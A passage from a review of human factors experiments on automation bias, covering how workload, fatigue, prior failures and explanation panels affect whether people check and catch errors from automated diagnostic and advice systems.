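Manzey and colleagues concluded that many of the students who missed the error were still checking but no longer paying attention to what they saw. They call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The timing is consistent with this explanation but can't prove it. Students who noticed a contradiction would probably stop to think about it, so the extra seconds may be a result of noticing it rather than the reason they noticed it. A student who carried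 on at the usual pace might also have seen the contradiction and quickly dismissed it.

The second experiment was designed to tell these possibilities apart. Its 88 engineering students all used the version of AFIRA that carries out repairs. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis at the end, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what AFIRA had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported the experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010), where they used the answers and the click logs to sort the errors into three kinds.

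Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened everything they needed.
- Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened everything, could report the contradiction, and had followed AFIRA anyway. He gave no clear reason.

Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, despite having opened both, according to the log. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

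The striking contrast between four out of five and four out of 77 overstates how much recall can show about attention. Students who noticed the contradiction were more likely to remember the reading because it had exposed a mistake, however much attention they had paid to it beforehand. The questions also came after the decision, so a student who had taken in the low flow but misunderstood it might have forgotten the number by then.

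Those three students wrongly reported a standard nitrogen flow, which is what they should have seen if AFIRA's diagnosis had been right. They may have barely looked at the reading and filled in the expected value when asked, or they may have looked with that value already in mind and seen what they expected. Either way, they clicked to display the reading, but the contradiction had no effect on their decision. After the first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had thought confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes, was an unlikely explanation, because the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis. The three wrong answers make that explanation harder to dismiss.

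The display may also have contributed. The readings disappear after 10 seconds, and some checks require comparing two of them, so a participant may have to remember one number while opening the next. People might fail this way less often if the display kept both numbers visible or showed the difference between them.

### What people learn from a failure

The second experiment also tested whether experiencing one failure protects people against the next. Half of the 88 students began their session with a wrong diagnosis from AFIRA. In each half, some students saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others saw 20. All expected five blocks of work, so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

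| Earlier wrong diagnosis | Accepted the final one after 5 correct | Accepted it after 20 correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

The early failure cut the errors from nine to two. These numbers are small, and the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual threshold if the students who had not met a failure had made two fewer errors. The click logs are consistent with the result, however. Among the students who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, those who had met a failure at the start opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. For a fault with four necessary readings, that is one omission in about ten faults compared with one in about three. This small gap can matter when only one reading contradicts the diagnosis. The published results do not show whether the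 early failure mainly prevented incomplete checks or inattentive ones.

The students also rated how much they trusted AFIRA. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as AFIRA made more correct diagnoses, but it never reached the level of the group that had seen only correct diagnoses before the final failure. Checking stayed close to complete through all four blocks, even as trust returned. If trust directly controlled how much people check, the students should have started skipping readings again, so a supervisor's trust rating is a poor substitute for a record of which readings they opened.

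The Bayesian model of checking would predict roughly that pattern. Suppose the students began with an estimate equivalent to one error in 50 diagnoses, or 2%. One failure raises it to 2 in 51, or 3.9%. After 20 correct diagnoses it falls to 2 in 71, or 2.8%, which is still above the initial 2%. The same arithmetic shows why 20 correct diagnoses may have affected students no more than five did. Without a failure, the estimate is 1.8% after five and 1.4% after 20, too small a difference to change behaviour much. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a long run of success leads people to neglect checking. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years in real work, while their experiment allowed only hours.

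People seem to learn from a failure about the particular function that failed. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on AutoCAMS. For half of them, AFIRA raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter made sure they knew. The other half were told only that failures might occur. In the test, AFIRA correctly reported the first nine faults, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The analysis covers 23 students because one did not follow the instructions.

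Someone who doubts the alarm has to check the readings even when everything seems fine, so Bahner and colleagues counted clicks during the two minutes before each fault. Students who had experienced missed alarms opened 19.06 readings a minute, compared with 14.43 for those who had only heard the warning. When AFIRA first stayed silent during the test, 18.2% of the experienced group failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 80% of the other group. At the second silence the figures were 18.2% and 22.2%, apparently because the other group had by then experienced one missed alarm too.

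None of this carried over to the diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis, and 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. (The 60% is not directly comparable with the 93.5% in the later experiment, which covers only necessary readings.) Students who had learned that AFIRA could overlook a fault still assumed that it could identify the faults it found. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to look at the readings more often while no alarm was on.

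Forty-five people at another laboratory trained on a similar simulation, returned for testing a week later, and showed the same gap. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses generally led to many more errors than missed faults did.

This specificity is partly sensible, because an unreliable alarm is not strong evidence of an unreliable diagnosis, and distrusting the whole machine after one fault would waste time. However, it makes training harder. Bahner and colleagues recommend that trainees experience failures of every main function they will supervise, but designers may not know in advance all the ways a system can fail.

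These experiments also only partly support the pessimism in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* about training and instructions as remedies for automation bias. Every group had heard explicit warnings and many students still accepted wrong diagnoses, which supports the finding about instructions. But training in which the aid actually failed did reduce errors of this kind, although it did not eliminate them.

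The share of people who made the error despite a full check varies widely between experiments. In Bahner's experiment, about 20% of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed. The figure was 61% in the first of the 2012 experiments and 45% in the second. Over the first nine faults, Bahner's students who later caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later missed it. Opening the information clearly helps when people often leave it closed, but once nearly everyone opens nearly everything, the remaining errors depend more on whether people take it in.

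### Tired supervisors, and the missing test of workload

In one experiment, students checked more when they were exhausted than when they were rested, though one might expect exhausted people to save effort by checking less. Thirty-two engineering students used AutoCAMS in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and one from 4 to 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the night session first. With AFIRA's help, they opened 97% of the necessary readings at night and 92% by day, and took an average of 22.7 seconds at night and 19.6 by day. The wrong diagnosis came near the end of each student's second session, so half of them were tired when they met it and half were rested. Seven of the 16 rested students accepted it, compared with one of the 16 tired students.

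While taking this extra care at night, the students rated their workload and effort higher and responded more slowly to the communication icon. They seem to have known that they were impaired and to have put the diagnosis ahead of the side task. The experimenters suspected that this might happen only when the overall workload is fairly low, because a tired person then has some capacity left to compensate.

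The result suggests that not every strain on a supervisor reduces checking. The tasks were the same by day and by night, so the result does not show the effect of a heavier workload. Checking the diagnosis was also part of the students' main job. Supervisors who regard checking as a side task could drop it out of the same instinct to protect the main one.

The 2012 experiments also don't show whether heavy workload made participants skip readings. Every group had the same carbon dioxide log and communication icon tasks. A student who skipped a reading may have been too busy to open it, but nobody can tell without a lower-workload condition for comparison. The closest comparison is in the first experiment, and it runs against the usual assumption that busier people check less. Reported workload fell most in the group whose AFIRA carried out the repairs, yet this group accepted diagnoses fastest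 and skipped the most control actions. These participants were certainly not the most heavily loaded, and they may have checked less because the aid made it so easy to move on. But they had a different aid as well as less work, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

This kind of simulation could be used for a direct test. *Instantaneous mental workload assessment using time–frequency analysis and semi-supervised learning* describes a related version in which the operator's load depends mainly on how many subsystems they must control by hand and how sensitive the controls are. An experimenter could raise either while keeping the aid, the hidden readings and the scoring the same.

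## Experiments on watching visible panels under heavy load

Psychologists who have varied the workload have mostly used a flight simulation that is simpler than AutoCAMS and keeps every gauge on the screen. A person who misses a failure therefore either didn't look at the gauge in time or looked and didn't notice.

### Three jobs on one screen

The simulation is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, from NASA's Langley Research Center. Most recent experiments use its second version, MATB-II. It doesn't imitate any particular aircraft, and students can learn it quickly. In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022), undergraduates practiced for 12 minutes before the experiment.

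Participants had three tasks. In the tracking task, a circle kept drifting out of a dotted square, and the participant pulled it back with a joystick. In the fuel task, two tanks lost 1,000 and 500 units a minute, and the participant refilled them by clicking on pumps. Each pump moved 900 units a minute, so one pump couldn't keep up with the faster-draining tank, and pumps occasionally failed for ten seconds. Automation helped only with the third task, system monitoring. Four vertical gauges showed the temperature and pressure of two engines, with pointers that normally hovered around the middle. When a pointer reached the end of its gauge, the automation was supposed to turn off a green light and turn on a red one.

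The automation can fail in two ways. In a false alarm, the red light comes on while all four pointers are normal. In a miss, a pointer runs to the end of its gauge and the light stays green. A false alarm is fairly easy to catch because the red light prompts the participant to look at the gauges. To catch a miss, the participant has to check the gauges without a prompt, much as a supervisor has to decide to open a closed panel.

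Experimenters can raise the load by making the tracking harder. Sato and colleagues doubled the frequency of the force that pushes the circle off course, from 0.06 to 0.12 Hz, and did not change the gauges or the automation. If people then watch the gauges differently, the extra tracking work is the likely reason.

### Steady automation and competing work

The experiments that tied complacency to competing work are older than MATB-II, but they used the same three tasks. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a PC flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants did the tracking and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed either low or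 high for some participants and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation kept changing. Predictability may matter more than a good record, which can't fully explain the difference because the constant condition included automation whose reliability was always low. People who have watched a machine perform at one level for 20 minutes have a settled idea of what it will do, while a change every 10 minutes keeps giving them reasons to check.

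When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference. So steady automation led people to neglect the gauges only when they had other tasks as well. This counts against boredom as the main explanation, because watching four gauges for half an hour is surely duller without the other two tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues called their results the first empirical evidence that complacency caused by automation harms performance.

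The single-task result is less informative about reliability than it seems. People with nothing else to do can look at the gauges almost continuously, and once they catch nearly every failure, reliability has little room to make a difference. The comparison also jumps from no competing work to two extra jobs, without testing what happens when those jobs get harder. And detection was the outcome, so a participant who missed a malfunction may have been looking at the fuel tanks or straight at the gauge. (Bagheri and Jamieson, using their sampling model, doubted that complacency was the right explanation for results of this kind.)

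Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people pay less attention to reliable automation than to unreliable automation. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), participants used MATB-II for three 30-minute trials with automation that was either 50% or 90% reliable. They monitored worse with the more reliable automation, although how much they trusted it appeared to have little effect.

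### Load, misses and false alarms

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 participants each supervise several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, under both low and high workload. High workload clearly worsened their detection of automation failures, while reliability had almost no effect. Participants were already dividing their attention among displays under low workload, so this result goes beyond comparisons of one task with several.

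Participants overlooked the automation's misses at about 2.5 times the rate of its false alarms. We would expect this difference if people mostly look when something prompts them. A designer who tests only false alarms will therefore probably overestimate how well supervisors catch errors.

The eye tracker showed that participants spread their attention roughly equally over the three displays throughout the experiment. A display that is 70% reliable goes wrong 30 times in 100, and one that is 95% reliable goes wrong 5 times. Under the formula for when a check is worth its time, checking the 70% display is worth six times as much as checking the 95% display, if they are otherwise the same. Participants either hadn't learned which display was worst or hadn't acted on it. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people start from system-wide trust, forming one judgement of the whole system and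 applying it to every part.

Bahner's AutoCAMS students judged the alarm and the diagnoses separately, but those are different functions, and the students knew which one had failed. People watching several similar displays have to work out the differences between them from scattered errors, some of which they never notice. People may need clear differences in function, or knowledge of which part failed, to judge each part separately.

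The even split is weak evidence about whether high workload reduced looking, because a person can divide their attention equally among three displays while giving each less than before.

### Harder tracking, less looking

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) tested that more directly, with MATB-II and an eye tracker. Undergraduates did the tracking by hand and monitored the gauges with the help of automation that was 70% reliable. When the tracking was harder, they looked less at the gauges and rated the automation as less trustworthy, although its reliability had not changed. Their monitoring performance, however, did not differ between the two levels of load.

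Two follow-ups from the same research group had mixed success in repeating this result. In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019), 40 people did the same two tasks. The experimenters told half of them that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment, a threat they didn't carry out. Neither harder tracking nor the threat detectably changed how long people looked at the gauges. The only sign of load in the eye movements was that a larger share went from the gauges back to the tracking task, 46% compared with 41%.

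The hard tracking task may not have added enough load, since participants rated their workload at 51.7 with hard tracking and 49.8 with easy tracking, on a scale that runs to 126. The threat of having to repeat the experiment did raise perceived risk, which was 44 out of 60 among people who heard the threat and 30 among the others. But repeating a class-credit experiment is a mild risk, so the threat's failure to change where people looked is weak evidence about serious risks such as engine fires.

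In the 2022 experiment, Sato and colleagues added the fuel task, and this time workload ratings rose from 66 to 77. They also gave each participant a tracking target based on that person's performance in practice. The "tracking priority" group had to do better than in practice, while the "equal priority" group could do worse. The analysis included results from 34 participants.

| Share of time looking at | Easy tracking | Hard tracking | Equal priority | Tracking priority |
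|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 32% | 46% | 27% | 51% |
| Gauges | 13% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Fuel | 45% | 36% | 50% | 31% |

When tracking was harder, participants spent less time on both of the other tasks. The share of time they spent looking at the gauges fell by two percentage points, which is about 24 seconds in a 20-minute block, or 15% less than with easier tracking. The evidence for this drop is fairly strong, because the data were about 15 times as likely if load affects looking at the gauges as if it doesn't. Participants also took about half a second longer to respond to warnings. Their error rate on real faults rose from 6% to 9%, but their errors on false alarms did not increase.

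The instruction about priorities had a larger effect than increasing the load by doubling the frequency of the disturbance. People told to put tracking first spent 10% of their time on the gauges, compared with 14% in the other group. They made errors on 11% of real faults, compared with 3%, and took more than a second longer to respond.

Both follow-up experiments left out misses because Karpinsky and colleagues had found no difference between misses and false alarms in performance or trust. This gap matters for optional information because every fault came with a red light. The participants' errors therefore show how load affects the response to a warning, not the response to the silent failures that gave Foroughi's participants much more trouble.

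### Fewer looks or poorer noticing

To catch a silent failure, a person has to look at the gauge before the evidence disappears and then notice what is wrong. The chance of catching it is the chance of looking in time multiplied by the chance of noticing the problem once they look. Suppose someone looks in time for 80% of failures and notices 90% of those, so they catch 72% overall. If extra work means they look in time for only 60% of failures, but they still notice 90% of those, they catch 54%. They would also catch 54% if they still looked in time for 80% of failures but noticed only 67.5% of those.

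A detection rate can't distinguish between the last two cases. The single-task comparison by Parasuraman and colleagues and the workload effect that Foroughi and colleagues found are both detection results, so either could come from fewer looks, poorer noticing or both. Karpinsky's experiment and the two follow-ups separately measured the share of time people spent looking at each task.

Karpinsky's participants looked less under load and did no worse, so they may have been looking more than they needed to when the tracking was easy. In the 2022 experiment, people looked less and did slightly worse, as would be expected if they were no longer looking often enough. In the 2019 experiment, time spent looking at the gauges did not detectably change, but errors on real faults rose from 19% to 26% with the harder tracking. The evidence for that increase was too weak to count for much, but a real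 increase would suggest that people were noticing faults less well or responding more hastily.

If a researcher averages gaze and errors over a 20-minute block, the two averages together still don't show how likely a person is to notice something on each look. The researcher needs to know where the person was looking during each failure. Li and Li take this approach in *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, which studies warnings in a simulated control tower. They use eye tracking and machine learning to sort missed warnings into "ordinary blindness", misinterpretation, and looking but failing to see, and argue that each needs its own countermeasure.

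Heavy load may reduce how much supervisors take in when they look, as well as how often they look. Some students using AutoCAMS looked at information without taking it in at an ordinary load, and a heavier load could plausibly make this more common. In two of the three experiments that measured looking, people looked modestly less under heavy load. The experiments mostly did not measure how load affects noticing.

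### Does load take time or change trust?

A busy supervisor might look at a panel less simply because other work takes up the time. Alternatively, load might change how much supervisors trust the automation, and that trust might determine how much they look. The usual account of complacency is the second explanation, in which busy people rely on the automation, come to trust it more, and stop checking.

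Karpinsky's results don't fit that explanation, because trust and looking both fell under load. People who trust a machine less ought to watch it more, so the fall in trust can't easily explain the fall in looking. Sato and colleagues propose that looking less lowers trust, because people who are busy tracking see less of what the automation does, misjudge how well it works, and rate it lower.

The follow-ups make even that link doubtful. They measured one kind of trust, confidence in how well the automation performs, with five questions that give a score of up to 60. In the 2019 experiment, the score fell under load from 46.3 to 42.8 among people who hadn't heard the threat and rose from 45.2 to 48.5 among those who had. Neither change is convincing alone, but there was reasonable evidence that load affected the two groups differently. (The 2022 paper reverses this result, describing it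 as a loss of trust that occurs only under high risk.) Trust therefore shifted, but time on the gauges did not detectably change.

In the 2022 experiment, looking changed in one group even though trust did not. Higher load lowered the average trust score from 45.5 to 40.4 in the equal-priority group, but the average in the tracking-priority group was 42.8 at both levels of load. There was no sign that load affected looking differently in the two groups. Sato and colleagues had predicted the reverse, with trust holding steady in the equal-priority group. They suggest that prioritizing tracking may have kept people from shifting attention to the automation, and so from updating their opinion of it. That is possible, but they offered this explanation to account for a result they had not predicted.

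The better-supported explanation is that heavy load leaves people less time to look at the panels. But the tracking task alone doesn't determine how much time they spend looking at them. The effect of the priority instruction suggests that people divide their looks according to what they think their job is, as the value term in the SEEV model would predict.

Trust ratings were also poor predictors in a US Army experiment. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army aviators, averaging nearly 2,200 flight hours, on a version of MATB-II with a fourth task, communications. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators could hand any task to automation at any time. A prompt also offered automation when their performance on a task dropped below a threshold. The aviators filled in a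 questionnaire about their general readiness to trust automation before the trials and another about their trust in this automation after each trial.

In two questionnaires, aviators who were more willing to trust automation in general also rated this automation higher. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they left it on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted its prompts. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable made no difference either. Delegation did vary by task. Aviators delegated fuel management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but system monitoring in only 24.

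Workload did predict whether aviators accepted prompts. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't. Ranes and colleagues interpret accepting prompts under higher workload as a practical way to cope with limited attention. It may well have helped, since aviators who used more automation scored higher. But the prompts appeared when an aviator was already doing badly, so accepting one could reflect a need for help with that task as much as a general effect of being busy.

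The study had 17 participants, so its failure to find a link between trust and use doesn't prove that there is none. The choice of questionnaire may matter too. After each trial, the aviators filled in a standard checklist that Sato and colleagues had also used in 2022. In that earlier study, the checklist showed no clear effect of load, although the other questionnaire did. Switching automation on also differs from checking it, since an aviator who hands over the tracking may then watch it closely or forget about it. The Army researchers recorded eye movements during the trials, which could help to distinguish these two cases, but left them out of the analysis.

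## Experiments in which operators choose how much explanation to see

MATB-II always displays its gauges, so experiments with it can measure how often busy people look at information but not how often they ask for it. In the vehicle task, people click to ask for information, and the software records each click. Tatasciore and colleagues used this task in two experiments to find out how often students asked to see the Recommender's reasoning, what led them to ask, and whether having the choice made their decisions more accurate. They did not try to increase the students' workload. Other experiments by the same group did, but they did not let people choose how much explanation to see.

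### Asking before or after the advice

Before seeing any advice, the 73 students in the first experiment had to choose how much explanation they would get. Each mission began with six seconds in which they could study the map, the weights and the conditions on each vehicle's path, but not the vehicles' scores. They then rated the mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 and chose either less or more explanation. After that, the scores and the Recommender's plan appeared, and students had up to 24 seconds to accept the plan or pick the other vehicle. A label marked each mission as low or high risk. Students could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, and they lost more of it for a mistake on a high-risk mission than on a low-risk one.

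Students who chose less explanation still saw a table, with taller rows for the qualities the Recommender weighted more heavily. The fuller version also named the better vehicle on each quality and included three bar graphs showing the conditions the Recommender had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

Some missions were harder than others. If travel time had 80% of the weight and the other two qualities had 10% each, the student only needed to compare travel times, but if two qualities had 40% each, the student had to compare both. In a tenth of the missions where the Recommender proposed the right vehicle, its explanation included a mistake too small to change the answer. A student who opened the panel and found a mistake therefore still had to decide whether it mattered.

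Every student completed 50 missions in which they chose how much explanation to see, 50 with less explanation and 50 with more. The second experiment, with 88 new students, dropped the preview, the difficulty rating and the risk labels. The scores, the plan and the shorter explanation appeared at once, and students could click for the rest at any time during the mission's 30 seconds, so they could wait until something looked wrong.

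### Who asked, and for which missions

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which students chose more explanation | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 of 73 (16%) | 21 of 88 (24%) |
| Students who chose it every time | 4 of 73 (5%) | 12 of 88 (14%) |

Students did without the fuller explanation on most missions, even though it caused no delay or significant clutter. Seeing the advice first seems to have made little difference, but the two experiments also differed in several other ways.

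Participants varied widely around these averages in how often they asked for an explanation. In the second experiment, more than a third of the students either always asked or never asked. The rest asked on about 47% of missions, and the participants in the first experiment who asked only some of the time did so on about 43%.

In the first experiment, 57 students asked for more explanation on some missions but not others. They gave an average difficulty rating of 5.5 to the missions on which they wanted more explanation and 3.9 to the rest. Rating each mission just before choosing may have encouraged them to make the two answers consistent. But students in the second experiment didn't rate difficulty, and 63% of those who asked for more explanation at least once said afterwards that they had based their choice on difficulty. They mentioned missions with several relevant conditions or awkward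 combinations of weights.

Risk had no reliable effect on how often students asked. They asked on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be chance. This was a surprise because, according to Tatasciore and colleagues, people doing a similar task in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) verified the advice more and rejected more of the wrong advice when the risk was high.

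One possible reason for the discrepancy is that students can verify advice without opening an explanation. A student worried about a high-risk mission could recheck the map and leave the panel closed. But then high-risk missions should have taken longer or produced better decisions, and they did neither. The risk label seems to have changed nothing that the experimenters measured, so the students may not have cared much about it. Tatasciore and colleagues think this unlikely, because Loft and colleagues had set the risk in the same way and found an effect. But a slightly smaller bonus may matter to one group of students and not to another, and it is much less serious than the risk of losing a crew.

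### What students gained from the choice

Letting people choose how much explanation to see did not improve their decisions as Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped it would. In both experiments, their decisions were no more accurate than when everyone saw the fuller explanation. In the first, students accepted correct advice 88% of the time with less explanation, 92% with more and 91% when they could choose. How often they rejected wrong advice did not reliably differ between the three conditions. The second experiment had the same pattern.

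Choosing may have added to the workload. Students in the first experiment rated their workload higher after missions in which they could choose how much explanation to see than after the others. The second experiment measured workload more precisely, by asking for a rating after every mission, and found no difference.

These averages can't show whether students asked for the fuller explanation on the right missions. Comparing each student's accuracy with and without it would be misleading, because students tended to ask for it on the harder missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore hesitate to say that students asked too rarely.

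In the first experiment, the Recommender was right on 80 missions in 100, so raising the acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92% adds about three correct decisions per 100 missions. A student who never opened the panel lost roughly that many. This average loss was small, though it may have been greater on hard missions. The student also did not seem to miss many chances to catch the Recommender's mistakes.

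Students could check the advice thoroughly without opening the explanation panel, by working out the scores from the map, whereas participants in AutoCAMS could verify a diagnosis only by opening the readings. The 39% and 43% therefore measure how often students wanted help with checking, and students may also have checked the advice carefully in some of the remaining missions.

### An experiment in which people asked more often

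Participants wanted more explanation in a study by Vered and colleagues, in which an agent proposed ways of handling several simulated vehicles. Tatasciore and colleagues report that, in this study, people who could request parts of the agent's explanation asked for more on 68% of trials. They also decided faster than people who stepped through the whole explanation, trusted the agent more and were about as accurate.

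The faster decisions may be due in large part to the comparison with a stepped explanation, which takes time to go through whether or not the person needs every step. When Tatasciore and colleagues compared letting people choose with a panel that displayed everything at once, choosing was no faster. Letting people ask for an explanation may be faster than leading them through it, but no faster than keeping it in view.

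It is harder to explain why people asked on 68% of trials in one experiment but about 41% in the other two. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that their students may have asked less than they should have because they misjudged how difficult the missions were or how well they could manage alone. Excluding the students who never asked would raise the rates to about 47% in the first experiment and 56% in the second, which closes part of the gap.

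The tasks may account for the rest of the difference. An explanation is less useful to people who can work out the answer from what is on the screen, as the students could. People may also be more willing to ask for one piece of an explanation than for a whole panel. Tatasciore and colleagues expect people to ask more often when the automation is less reliable, though they haven't tested this. All three guesses could hold even if the two groups were equally diligent, and the contrast doesn't show that busier people ask less. Designers can't assume that a request rate from one system will hold in another.

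### When the explanation is always in view

One remedy for explanations that people often leave closed is to show them all the time. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments, including the two from 2025, that compared less and more explanation, always on display. On average, people with the fuller explanation made more accurate decisions and made correct ones faster. They also rated their workload lower and trusted the Recommender more. Accuracy improved because they accepted more of the good advice. They did not get better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

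In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues tested 131 students using the Recommender, which was right on 75% of missions. With the fuller explanation, students accepted 91% of its correct advice, compared with 86% otherwise, and rejected 73% of its wrong advice, compared with 72%. They also reached correct decisions about a second sooner.

| In every 100 missions | Less explanation | More explanation |
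|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 75) | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| All advice accepted | 71.5 | 75.0 |

The fuller explanation adds about four correct decisions per 100 missions, nearly all of them acceptances. About seven commission errors remain either way.

The finding about agreement sounds worse than these figures look, because of how researchers measure it. Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, the ability to tell good advice from bad, is

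d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and bias is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means that a person leans towards agreeing. With more explanation, the rate of agreeing with correct advice (H) rises from 0.86 to 0.91, while the rate of agreeing with wrong advice (F) barely changes, from 0.28 to 0.27. As a result, d′ rises from about 1.7 to 2.0. The bias c moves from −0.25 to −0.36, because it becomes more negative whenever H rises and F stays the same. In this experiment, then, a stronger bias towards agreement mostly meant agreeing more often when the Recommender was right.

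Fuller explanations sometimes do harm. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Bhaskara and others in which a fuller explanation made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling good advice from bad.

A fuller explanation does little to expose mistakes, perhaps because it comes from the same calculation as the score. When the Recommender fails to account for rain, the panel may put a green border around the wrong vehicle's bar, and the table may label that vehicle "better". A student who reads the panel without comparing it with the map may become more convinced that the wrong vehicle is the right choice.

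Two other experiments fit this account. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had 193 people choose vehicles with advice from a Recommender that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Showing how the Recommender had arrived at its scores stopped people from rejecting too much good advice from the less reliable version. But people still accepted too much bad advice from the more reliable one, even though they had to say on every mission whether its information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people look less closely at automation with a good record. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), the additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. If it mainly helped people solve the problem for themselves, it should have been useful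 without one.

The 2024 experiment with 131 students also tested whether confidence labels could show when the Recommender's advice needed a closer look. About half of the students saw a label on each recommendation and learned that "highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60% of the time. They took longer over the somewhat confident advice and rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations in that category, compared with 64% when the Recommender was highly confident. But they also rejected more of the good advice labeled somewhat confident, and overall they did no better than students without labels. If the labels had led students to study the panel, the fuller explanation should have helped more on missions where the Recommender was only somewhat confident, but it didn't. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback to help people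 adjust their trust also brought no gain in accuracy.

Tatasciore and colleagues give the usual account, that students leave the panel closed to save effort because a fuller explanation takes more processing. The pooled results complicate this account, since people decide faster and find the work easier when the explanation is always in view. Lack of practice may be the reason students still leave it closed. In the second of the 2025 experiments, the fuller explanation made no difference in the students' first set of missions. By the last set, students who had it were faster and better at telling good advice from bad than those with the shorter version. A student who gives up on the panel early would therefore put in the effort of reading it but stop before it helps.

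### Less time and more to do

The experiments described so far did not involve a heavy workload. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in the vehicle task. The shorter limit was severe, since students in the experiment with confidence labels took about 11 seconds on average to decide correctly when they had 25. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher. A fuller explanation improved their accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure.

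An experiment on competing tasks that Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft published in 2023 had a similar result. They summarise it as showing that more explanation did not make up for the disadvantage of having other work to do by hand. In both experiments, people with the fuller explanation were also more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

The explanation's failure to offset the loss of accuracy under time pressure doesn't show that busy people ignored it, though Tatasciore and Loft do think that time pressure affects how people process it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that people with plenty of time make 80% of decisions correctly with less explanation and 85% with more. If a tight limit lowers these figures to 70% and 75%, accuracy falls by ten points either way, but the fuller explanation still raises it by five. If people had stopped reading the explanation, that five-point benefit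 would have disappeared. To show that load makes people neglect the explanation, researchers would have to find that its benefit shrinks as load rises, or record directly that people look at it less.

Some people may be more vulnerable to that than others. Tatasciore and colleagues mention unpublished data in which the fuller explanation helped people more if they were good at focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions. If using an explanation depends on this ability, extra tasks that compete for attention could plausibly make the explanation harder to use, but the data don't test that directly.

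In both experiments, the researchers also decided how much explanation people would see. A participant with 12 seconds could skim the panel or overlook it, but couldn't leave it closed. The 2025 experiments let participants leave the explanation closed, but didn't vary the time limit or add other tasks. Tatasciore and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment that offered a similar choice, by Vered and colleagues. So these experiments don't show whether people click for an explanation less often when they are busier.

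### A panel that explained itself to Army aviators

The US Army laboratory that had studied when aviators hand tasks to automation later tested whether explaining the automation would add to their workload. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, worked on the laboratory's four-task version of MATB. Software estimated each aviator's workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate passed an upper limit, the software selected the task whose removal would help most. In some sessions it took over that task automatically, and in others it only suggested taking it over, by turning a switch red.

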